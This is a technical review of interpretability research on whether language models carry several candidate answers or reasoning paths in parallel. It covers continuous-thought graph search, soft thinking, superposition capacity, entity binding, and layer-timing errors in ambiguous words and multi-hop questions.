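*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a response by two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of comments with the Anthropic team before publication, and the team's paper changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed corresponds to ignition in the brain, which involves recurrent loops that a transformer's forward pass lacks.

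Ma and colleagues raise a different objection, that having words available throughout a model does not show that its computations share one workspace. Each type of task could have its own store, or the information could be spread over many components. They compared these possibilities by saving a hidden state before choosing the next task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a single shared code gave the most compact description of how the state affected later answers. Blocking the paths associated with this code removed about 75% of the effect of an edit, compared with 15% for similar control paths.

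This supports the idea of a shared store, but only relative to the alternatives that Ma and colleagues tested. Their method also wrongly identified a shared code in one of 12 small models built without one. And a store that many computations can read could just as well hold a single choice the model has already made as several candidates.

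## Can a model carry several reasoning paths from one step to the next?

The model could represent both "rabbit" and "habit" at one position because it did not have to write either word until the end of the line. Longer problems give a model less opportunity to delay a choice, because language models usually solve them by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. At the end of each forward pass, the software samples one token from the output probabilities and uses its embedding as the next input. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 and "right" has 0.4, the software adds only one of them to the text. If it samples "left", the embedding is the same as if "left" had a probability of 0.99.

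The cached keys and values may still hold traces of the option the model didn't sample, but the final layer passes on only the sampled token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that token conveys less than 16 bits. To explore both branches, the model has to write out one, return to where they split, and write out the other.

Coconut (chain of continuous thought), a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's output vector back in as the next input without sampling a token. Each vector fed back this way is called a continuous thought, and it could in principle carry several candidates in superposition from one pass to the next. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

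### A search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a two-layer transformer could use such thoughts to search a graph. The prompt lists the graph's one-way edges, then two candidate destinations and a starting vertex. Exactly one candidate is reachable, and the model has to name it. Each edge takes up three tokens: its start vertex, its end vertex and a marker. The search then works as follows:

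1. In the first layer, each edge marker attends to the two positions before it and copies both ends of the edge into separate parts of its own vector. At other tokens, the heads responsible attend to the start of the text, where they do no harm.
2. In the second layer, the current thought supplies the query, and each edge marker supplies its start vertex as the key. The thought therefore attends to every edge that starts at a vertex it already contains. The head copies the end vertices of those edges and adds them to the thought.
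3. The MLP removes any vertex whose weight is below a threshold, which clears out noise from stray attention, and gives all the others the same weight.

If $V_c$ is the set of vertices within $c$ steps of the start, and $u_v$ is the embedding of vertex $v$, the thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Computer scientists call this a breadth-first search, because it reaches everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

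Suppose the edges are S → A, S → B, A → C, B → C, B → D, D → G and X → H. The search starts at S, and the candidates are G and H.

| Thought | Vertices it contains | Weight of each | Edges it attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 | S → A, S → B |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 | the same two, A → C, B → C, B → D |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 | the same five, D → G |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, G | 0.41 | |

Thought 1 matches five edges equally well, so each edge gets a fifth of the attention. The head adds 0.2 each to A, B and D, and 0.4 to C because two edges lead there. S, A and B already had 0.58 each, so the weights become 0.58 for S, 0.78 each for A and B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D. The MLP makes the weights equal, and normalization scales each to 0.45.

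To answer, the model combines the last thought with an equal boost for both candidates, G and H. The last thought also raises G's score but not H's, so the model picks G. A model that writes one vertex at a time would have to choose between A and B after S. If it chose A, it would reach a dead end at C and have to go back.

The thought carries a set of vertices, not a set of paths. Thought 3 contains G but no record that the route goes through B and D. This is enough here because the task only requires identifying which candidate is reachable. The search also advances only one edge per pass, whereas path merging across positions can double its reach with every layer.

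Zhu and colleagues prove that this design solves the problem for every graph up to a chosen size. It needs about $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the distance in edges between the two connected vertices that are furthest apart. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes out tokens, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ vertices. A graph with 100 vertices and a diameter of 10 would therefore take about 10 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that tokens need that many steps, a question Zhu and colleagues leave open. Their design also needs vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary.

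### Do trained models search this way?

The proof shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds such weights, the researchers trained two-layer models from scratch on graph questions that take three or four steps. In the first stage of training, the model produced one continuous thought and then had to predict the first vertex on the correct path. In the second stage, it produced two thoughts and had to predict the second vertex, and so on.

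The two-layer model with continuous thoughts got almost every answer right. Two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning, or answered immediately, got about 75% right, where guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning reached 83%. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to written reasoning, because the training examples contained only correct paths, so the model never practiced backing out of a dead end.

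In the first layer, edge markers attended almost entirely to the two ends of their edge, as in the design. In the second layer, the thoughts attended mostly to edges they could reach. The table gives the average attention per edge, summed over the edge's three tokens and all eight heads. "Frontier" edges start exactly as many steps from the root as the search has reached, and some of them lie on the correct path.

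| Type of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reachable, on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier and the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The trained model therefore favours the frontier over other reached vertices, and by step 4 it gives the correct path several times as much attention as the average frontier edge. The thoughts show the same order. They are closer to the embeddings of frontier vertices than to those of other reachable vertices, and closest to those on the correct path.

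To test whether this preference comes from training on the correct path, the researchers trained another model to predict a random frontier vertex at each stage. It was also almost perfect, and its thoughts leaned towards the correct path in much the same way, which the researchers could not explain.

These measurements come from reading attention and activations, and the attention scores are averages over many graphs, so the averaging trap applies. At step 4, scores for frontier edges had a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so many of these edges must have received much less than the average. Editing a single thought would be a direct test. In the example, subtracting B from thought 1 should remove D from thought 2 but leave C, which is also reachable through A. If D remained, the model would have to be getting it from somewhere other than thought 1.

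### Why does training keep several branches?

Each training example shows only one path, so it is not obvious why the model would keep any others. The same group studied this question in a follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They analysed a simplified model in which the first layer already copies the ends of each edge and the second uses raw attention scores without a softmax. The model then has only one number to learn for generating thoughts, a matching score $\mu$, which sets how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at its own vertices. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of vertex $v$ in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

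$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where the sum covers all the vertices in the thought that have an edge to $v$. If $\mu$ is zero, the search never advances. Any positive $\mu$ gives some weight to every newly reachable vertex. But a large $\mu$ strongly favours vertices with many incoming edges, even though this says little about whether they lead to the goal.

During training, a softmax turns these weights into a probability $p_v$ for each vertex, and the model learns to make the next vertex on the correct path more likely. If $d_v$ is the number of edges that lead to $v$ from vertices in the current thought, $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to

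$$d_{\text{correct}} - \sum_v p_v d_v$$

$\mu$ grows until the average number of incoming edges, weighted by the model's own predictions, equals the number of edges coming into the correct vertex. In the example, the correct step after thought 1 is D, which has one incoming edge, while C has two. If the model trained only on this step and on copies of this graph with the vertices relabelled, $\mu$ would stop at about 1.36. C would then have a probability of 0.24 and D 0.11, so the model would keep both branches. If $\mu$ were 5, C would have 0.79 and D only 0.04.

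The score $\mu$ can also grow without limit. This happens if the correct vertex is the one with the most incoming edges, because the average always stays below that vertex's count. It also happens if training rewards the model for predicting any reachable vertex, because a larger $\mu$ always shifts more probability onto reachable vertices. Training on a single path can therefore keep the model's options more balanced than training that accepts all of them.

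Zhu and colleagues tested this prediction on a full two-layer transformer, which answered 96.2% of the test questions correctly. The gap between the attention scores of frontier edges and other edges rose during the first stage and levelled off at around 60, after about 125 passes through the data. When the researchers rewarded any reachable vertex instead, the gap kept growing. Once the model had learned to give frontier edges higher scores for one thought, it needed much less training to do so for two. It then did so for a third and fourth thought without being trained to produce them.

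The plateau fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the branches stay balanced. In an ordinary softmax, a gap of 10 gives one edge 22,000 times the weight of another, so a gap of 60 could leave other edges with practically no attention. Keeping several branches depends on how close the frontier edges' scores are to one another, which this gap does not measure.

### Existing language models mostly follow the top token

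Researchers have also tried to do something similar with existing models without retraining them. In a method called soft thinking, the next input is a mix of token embeddings, weighted by the model's output probabilities. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 and "right" has 0.4, the input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times that of "right". Before mixing the embeddings, the software discards the least likely tokens. When the most likely token is the one that ends the reasoning, the model switches back to ordinary text.

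Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Soft thinking scored lower than ordinary sampled reasoning in 21 of the 24 comparisons, with one tie. The table gives the average score over the eight benchmarks. (The paper prints slightly different averages in three places, by up to 1.2 points, which do not match its own individual scores.)

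| Model | Always the top token | Sampled tokens | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.8 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

To find out why, the researchers ran QwQ-32B on competition problems and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. They compared the model's next-word prediction after the mixed input with its predictions after the top token alone and the second token alone. The mixed input usually gave almost the same prediction as the top token, and often a completely different one from the second token. Removing the second token from the mix would therefore have changed little, so this candidate mostly fails the test of use, at least for the next word.

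This result alone could just mean that the top token usually had nearly all the weight. A second test used more balanced mixes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two leading tokens, at steps where those tokens led to different continuations. The researchers then applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words each layer made most likely. In the first two or three layers, words from both continuations became more likely. After that, the top token's words dominated and the second token's became less likely.

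The blended country names in Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly, and they too were an input that ordinary text never produces.

Wu and colleagues argue that this makes soft thinking greedy. The model follows the top token, which makes its favoured continuation even more likely at the next step. They strung together the top tokens from soft thinking and compared the text with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the top token. The text was much closer to greedy decoding than sampled reasoning was. But the overlap shrank as the reasoning went on, so the other tokens did have some influence. The scores also only partly fit this explanation. Soft thinking matched greedy decoding for the DeepSeek model, but did worse for QwQ and better for Skywork.

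### Does adding noise restore parallel reasoning?

As a remedy, the researchers randomly perturb the weights before mixing the embeddings. The version that worked best, called Gumbel-Softmax, adds a random number $g_i$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $\pi_i$ and computes new weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\big)}$$

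They set $\tau$, which controls how evenly the weight is spread, to 0.5. Suppose "left" and "right" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5. The new weights are 0.14 and 0.86, so "right" now leads. Over many draws, the share of draws in which each token leads matches its original probability, so "right" leads 40% of the time.

With this noise, soft thinking scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than sampled reasoning on average. Noise drawn from a Dirichlet distribution also improved on plain soft thinking but beat sampled reasoning for only one of the three models. It tended either to put almost all the weight on one token or to leave the original weights nearly unchanged.

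The improvement does not show that the models had begun to follow several paths at once. Each token has the largest weight in the mix exactly as often as ordinary sampling would pick it, so the noise may help mainly by letting different runs take different paths. The small advantage over sampling suggests that the other tokens in the mix also help, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to the richer information in the mix, not to parallel reasoning.

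### When do latent reasoning models commit to an answer?

Unlike the models in these tests, Coconut models train with continuous thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined pretrained models of about 124 million to 4 billion parameters that had learned to reason this way. Some used Coconut, and others used CODI, which trains a model's continuous thoughts to match the activations of a model that writes out its reasoning. All produced six thoughts before answering.

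The researchers first replaced one thought at a time with zeros and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this changed roughly 10–20% of answers in several models, and more in some. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The steps that mattered more were often in the middle. So the thoughts affect the answers, but for most questions, no single thought is essential.

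They also measured how changing one step affected the answer the model would give if it stopped at a later step. In written reasoning, most of the effect appeared at the next step. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut models it often went from an early thought straight to the last one. This is possible because later thoughts can attend to all earlier ones, so a candidate missing from the latest thought may still be available from an earlier one.

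To find out whether rival answers persist, Li and colleagues used yes/no questions that a model sometimes answered one way and sometimes the other. At each step, they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and took the smaller one as a measure of superposition. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 scores 0.3, and the highest possible score is 0.5. They made these estimates in two ways:

- When they scored both answers with the model's own output probabilities, superposition was low from the first step. The output already leaned heavily towards one answer.
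- When they used a probe on the thoughts, superposition was much higher and dropped only at the last step. It was higher in CODI models than in Coconut models.

They conclude that the output leans towards one answer early, while the thoughts keep information about the other until late. The second half of this conclusion is less certain, because a probe that finds nothing useful in a thought will also give each answer about 0.5, which here counts as maximum superposition. A sharp drop at the last step could then mean that the answer first becomes readable there. The main text also describes the probe as converting a thought into next-word probabilities in a fixed context, but the appendix describes it as a classifier trained separately for each step.

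It is also unclear why the same question led to different answers. As Wu and colleagues point out, Coconut's thoughts involve no random choices. Unless something else varied, repeated runs would produce identical thoughts and differ only when the model sampled its final answer. A stronger test would remove the part of a thought that favours "no" and check whether the model answers "no" less often.

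### Why do the results disagree?

Training is the most obvious difference. The graph models were trained with continuous thoughts from the start, so they had learned to handle inputs that combined several vertices. The 32-billion-parameter models were trained only on inputs with one token at a time, so they had not learned to process a mix of tokens as separate alternatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture itself also favours a single path. The graph-search construction counts against any strict version of this claim, because it uses an ordinary transformer with causal attention and its thoughts are also sums of token embeddings.

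Whether a model can carry several paths probably also depends on the task. A graph search handles every branch in the same way, by looking up edges, and it can merge branches freely because only the set of reachable vertices matters. Sentences can't be merged this freely, because it matters which words belong together. Suppose one line of reasoning continues "let me" and another "I need". If the first input mixes "let" with "I" and the second mixes "me" with "need", the pairing is lost, and "let need" fits the two inputs as well as "let me" does. The same problem arises in a single attention head with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A model could avoid it by representing whole continuations in one vector, but it would have to learn to do so.

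How researchers measure superposition can also change the answer, as the two estimates for the yes/no questions show. But measurement is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because the near-perfect scores on graphs and the lower scores of soft thinking measure performance, which doesn't depend on how anyone reads the activations. To separate the effects of training and task, researchers could train the same model with continuous thoughts on both graphs and ordinary text, then give it the same balanced mixes in each. If it kept both candidates on graphs but only one in text, the task would be the main cause.

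### What can latent and written reasoning each compute?

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) ask which problems suit each method in principle. They describe a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, so the network has a size of seven and a depth of three.

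A model that writes tokens can work through the network one calculation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the network's size. A model with continuous thoughts can hold several results in the same vector and compute the next layer in one step, so the number of steps grows only with the network's depth. This requires vectors large enough to hold these results, and the proof allows a different model for each input length, with larger models for longer inputs.

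Xu and Sato also prove that, for inputs of length $n$, a model that writes only about $\log n$ tokens can solve only problems in the fixed-depth circuit class TC⁰. With about $\log n$ continuous thoughts, a model can solve every problem in TC¹, where circuit depth may grow with $\log n$. If TC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, which nobody has proved, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful at that number of steps. Written reasoning can still solve many of these problems by taking more steps.

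Their experiments used looped transformers, which feed back the vectors at every position instead of only the last one, because these were easier to train than Coconut. The results therefore say little about how much a single continuous thought can carry. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
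| Whether a path connects two vertices | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Smallest number of edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models generally needed far fewer iterations to reach a similar accuracy, but each loop recomputes the whole sequence, so it takes more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato argue that the time taken is still comparable because modern hardware does this parallel work efficiently.

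Written reasoning has the advantage of randomness, because the model samples each step, whereas continuous thoughts always come out the same for the same input. Some quantities are hard to calculate exactly but easy to estimate from random trials, which written reasoning can run. One example is the number of combinations of true and false values that satisfy certain logical formulas. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can therefore make some estimates that latent reasoning cannot, assuming that some of these problems have no efficient method without randomness. When they trained models to produce random colourings of a graph, written reasoning covered the valid colourings more evenly, while the looped model concentrated on fewer of them.

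The proof covers latent reasoning without randomness, but researchers can add randomness, as Wu and colleagues did with soft thinking. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs several noisy chains of continuous thoughts on the same problem. In a one-billion-parameter model, at least one of eight noisy chains was correct on 58.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.5% for a single chain without noise. Each chain can follow a different path, but the paths are in separate runs instead of one vector, and something then has to choose among their answers.

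## Where does parallel updating break down?

Keeping all the hypotheses in one run would save computation, since each separate chain of reasoning requires more. But hypotheses can interfere with one another in a vector that holds many of them, and the model can confuse which parts belong together. Attention can also copy information from a word to another position before the model has determined what the word means.

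### How many candidates fit in one vector?

Suppose a model assigns each of 50,000 candidates a random unit vector in a residual stream with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. It stores a set of candidates by adding their vectors. A later layer checks whether a candidate is in the set by taking the dot product of that candidate's vector with the sum.

A candidate in the set adds 1 to its own reading. But random directions are only roughly perpendicular, so every other candidate in the set also adds or subtracts a little, typically $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64. With $k$ candidates in the set, these overlaps amount to noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ on every reading. Among $N$ absent candidates, the largest false reading is on average at most about

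$$\sqrt{2\ln N}\,\sqrt{k/d}$$

For 50,000 candidates, the first factor is about 4.7.

| Candidates in the set | Typical noise | Largest false reading, at most | Absent candidates that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.6 | about 2 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 1.2 | about 1,100 |

With 64 candidates in the set, a threshold of 0.6 separates nearly all the true readings from the false ones. With 256, the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them. The number of possible candidates matters much less than the number in the set, since going from 50,000 possible candidates to a million raises the largest false reading by only 13%.

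Weak hypotheses get lost first. A candidate with a weight of 0.9 adds noise of about 0.014 to every other candidate's reading, so the largest of 50,000 false readings could reach 0.065. A rival with a weight of 0.05 would therefore not stand out in a search through all the candidates, although a layer that checked only a few specific rivals could still find it.

These calculations assume random directions and a simple dot product. Specifying which 256 of 50,000 candidates are present takes about 2,300 bits, and 4,096 numbers can hold more than that, so a better code could fit more candidates. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) constructs one, proving that an attention head can average up to $s$ messages into one vector from which an MLP can recover every message. The code writes several copies of each message into different parts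 of a mostly empty vector, so some copies stay readable even if others overlap. But the required width grows as $s^4$, so doubling the number of messages takes 16 times the width. The proof also assumes the MLP can compute any function, however complicated.

Interference is usually less of a problem when features are mutually exclusive. In informal notes on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, Anthropic describes features for different ways of drawing each digit. Only one digit appears in each image, so these features can share directions with little interference. A model loses this advantage when it keeps features for several competing hypotheses active at once.

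It is unclear whether language models ever reach this limit. Measurements with the Jacobian lens showed about 25 active directions at a typical position in Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the 64 that would fit in the random code. A related open problem, listed in the same notes from Anthropic, is how a small model behaves when trained on a task that needs more working memory than the residual stream can easily hold.

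### Why mixtures lose their pairings

A model can also save space by storing the parts of a hypothesis separately. The transformers trained on five hidden processes did this, fitting 243 combinations into about ten dimensions. But storing the parts separately can lose information about which ones go together.

Suppose a model is unsure whether Ann chased Bob or Bob chased Ann. Write $c_A$ for a feature that means "Ann is the chaser", $t_A$ for "Ann is the target", and $c_B$ and $t_B$ for the same roles with Bob. An equal mix of the two possibilities is

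$$\tfrac12(c_A + t_B) + \tfrac12(c_B + t_A) = \tfrac12(c_A + t_A) + \tfrac12(c_B + t_B)$$

The right-hand side is an equal mix of "Ann chased Ann" and "Bob chased Bob". If later input establishes that Ann was the chaser, the model should output that she chased Bob. But this vector supports her having chased herself just as strongly.

One remedy is a joint feature for each combination, such as "Ann chased Bob". The number of features grows quickly, since 1,000 names give a million ordered pairs. An MLP can compute joint features, as the circuit that recognizes Markov chains does for neighbouring states. A model can also keep each hypothesis at its own position, or mark which parts belong together.

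### How language models mark what belongs together

Researchers have studied such markers in prompts that state several facts. These facts are all true together, so they are not rival hypotheses, but the model still has to track which items are paired.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B prompts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds matching "binding ID" vectors to "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". On this account, it identifies Bob's city by selecting the country whose vector matches Bob's.

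They tested this by swapping the markers while leaving the names and countries alone. Swapping the markers between the two countries cut accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the markers between the two people had the same effect, and making both swaps restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

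Markers can also interfere with each other. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the two markers close together in LLaMA 13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two options. They also found a question-answering task in which the model does not use this mechanism and instead attaches one item directly to the other.

Longer lists need more than one kind of marker. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took the vector at the last position of one prompt and patched it into another, just before the model retrieved its answer. A simplified pair of prompts shows why this is informative:

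| | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

If the patched vector means "look in the second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it means "look for the clause about Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should find that word in the original prompt and answer "pie".

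The researchers found all three kinds of signal. In a list of 20 clauses, the clause number largely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There it indicated a broad range of neighbouring clauses, while the other two signals each picked out a single clause. A formula combining all three signals matched Gemma 2 2B's output with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The clause number alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the clauses.

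In an ordinary prompt, all three signals point to the same answer and back each other up. After the patch, they support three different answers in one vector and compete to determine the model's output. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted as many as 10,000 tokens of filler text, the signal based on the question's key word weakened, and the clause number became even less precise in the first half of the list. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

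### Can one position hold two pairings?

A model can track which words belong together by adding a marker to each word's vector, but this only works while the words stay at separate positions. If a head averages the vectors for "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand", the result contains all four words and their markers, but no longer shows which marker went with which word. To keep both pairings in one vector, the model has to write each pairing into different directions.

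In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B prompts that described eight characters in four sentences each, with each description hinting at one of 15 traits. They trained a probe that could learn several ways of reading the same trait and choose among them at each position. The probe could read a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own description, and also well from the next character's. It used different directions in the two cases, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. The model therefore has one "slot" for the current character and another for the previous one. It represented earlier characters less clearly, except for the first in the list.

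The model used the two slots for different purposes. The slot for the previous character helped it answer questions such as who came after Alice. But for questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", the model used only the slot for the current character, although the previous character's trait could be read from the other slot.

Parallel updating can break down when a sentence forces two pairings onto one position. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. Because of the causal mask, "prepares" cannot attend to "food", which comes later, so the model has to connect "food" with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming at "food" or after it. Most models they tested struggled with such questions, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the open models were near chance. Claude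 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly, so the problem is not inherent to transformers, but it is unknown how those two models do it.

### Reading a word before its meaning is settled

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.8 that "bank" means a lender and 0.2 that it means a riverbank. An earlier mention of a fishing rod is 20 times as likely if the text is about a riverbank, so the probability of a lender should fall to 0.17. The causal mask lets "bank" attend to this evidence because it comes earlier in the text. But the update takes several layers, and a later word that attends to "bank" in a layer before the update is complete still gets a probability close to 0.8.

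Early layers at a new position read the early, unfinished representations of "bank", no matter how long ago the model processed the word.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) calls this a race condition, a computing term for a fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order. In the paper's example, Gemini correctly treated a user's "bank" as a riverbank in one reply but as a financial institution in the next.

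To study such errors, they gave Gemma 2 9B prompts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", then asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. The model had to answer both questions correctly, so guessing would give 25%. It did very well on the plain prompts, but adding irrelevant sentences made it much less accurate. With three added, it scored 50% on ambiguous words. They found similar problems when a prompt renamed a country's capital or contradicted a gender stereotype about a profession.

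Several results suggest that the question reads the key word only during a limited range of layers:

- Attention from the question to the key word peaked in the middle layers.
- The model's answer became identifiable at the last position at around layer 20, about halfway through the network.
- Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences raised it, but only in the first half of the network.

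Lepori and colleagues also had the model generate a description of the ambiguous word's vector at each layer. In one prompt where "bow" meant a ribbon, the model generated descriptions of a bow and arrow at layers 0 and 6, and of a decorative knot at layer 8. Irrelevant sentences delayed the correct description.

They then tried to repair the errors with back-patching, which copies a word's vector from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt. This gives the question access to the finished meaning in time. When they chose the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy on the ambiguous words rose by more than 30 percentage points. Adding random noise and keeping the best of many attempts helped much less.

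Back-patching also gives the word extra processing, which alone could explain the improvement. As a control, the researchers kept the patched vector fixed until the layer it came from, so it received no extra processing. The improvement was similar, which is good evidence that the order of the steps matters. But no single pair of layers worked as well for all questions, and the method requires knowing which word to patch, so it can help diagnose the errors but is not yet a practical solution.

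### Questions that need one fact to find another

A similar timing problem can occur when a model has to look up two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this in LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first answer typically appeared at the word "Imagine" in the early layers. Information about it reached the last position in the middle layers, and the second answer appeared there in later layers. The study excluded questions that the model could answer from a partial prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

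"Hopping Too Late" also examines two-step questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the answer to the first step appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model was wrong, compared with 8.9 when it was right. Back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, produced the correct answer for 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so a fixed pair would correct fewer.

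Back-patching may also help because the fact about John Lennon's wife may be available only in the early layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the model has identified Lennon. Sending his representation back to those layers could let them supply the fact.

Longer questions fit this sequence less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. When Llama 3 answered four-step questions correctly, they could read the final answer at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate answer at the subject only from layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions.

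On this account, the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and later attention layers select among them. Some errors would then come from poor recall or selection rather than from steps that finish too late. Alternatively, the model may guess some answers from part of the question, which would also make the final answer readable early. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

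### What more computation can fix

Written reasoning avoids the timing problem by starting a new forward pass. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer, and every later layer can use it. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. A model can also write out two interpretations of "bank" at separate positions so their parts don't mix. But each token takes another pass, and the model has to choose one token at a time. Sanford and colleagues prove that shallow transformers that rely on written steps cannot efficiently solve some problems that deeper ones solve in parallel.

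Adding filler tokens or repeating the prompt helps less with timing. The extra positions go through the same layers in parallel, so they give the model more working memory but no additional sequential steps. Repetition does help with the limits of the causal mask, because the second copy of an ambiguous word can attend to evidence that came after the first. Both methods require more computation and give the model a longer text to search, and the experiments with irrelevant sentences show that extra text can slow the interpretation of a word.

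A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times, works like back-patching at every position, without anyone choosing the layers. In the second round, the question's tokens can attend to a vector for "bank" that has already passed through every layer. Four rounds take about four times the computation of one, and the model has to learn to process its own output. In Gemma 2 9B, which was not trained this way, copying late vectors into the earliest layers often lowered accuracy.

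Lepori and colleagues suggest another design, in which the late layers at one position feed into the early layers at the next. Each new token could then use the finished interpretations of all earlier tokens. But the model would have to finish each token before starting the next, so it could no longer process a whole prompt in parallel.
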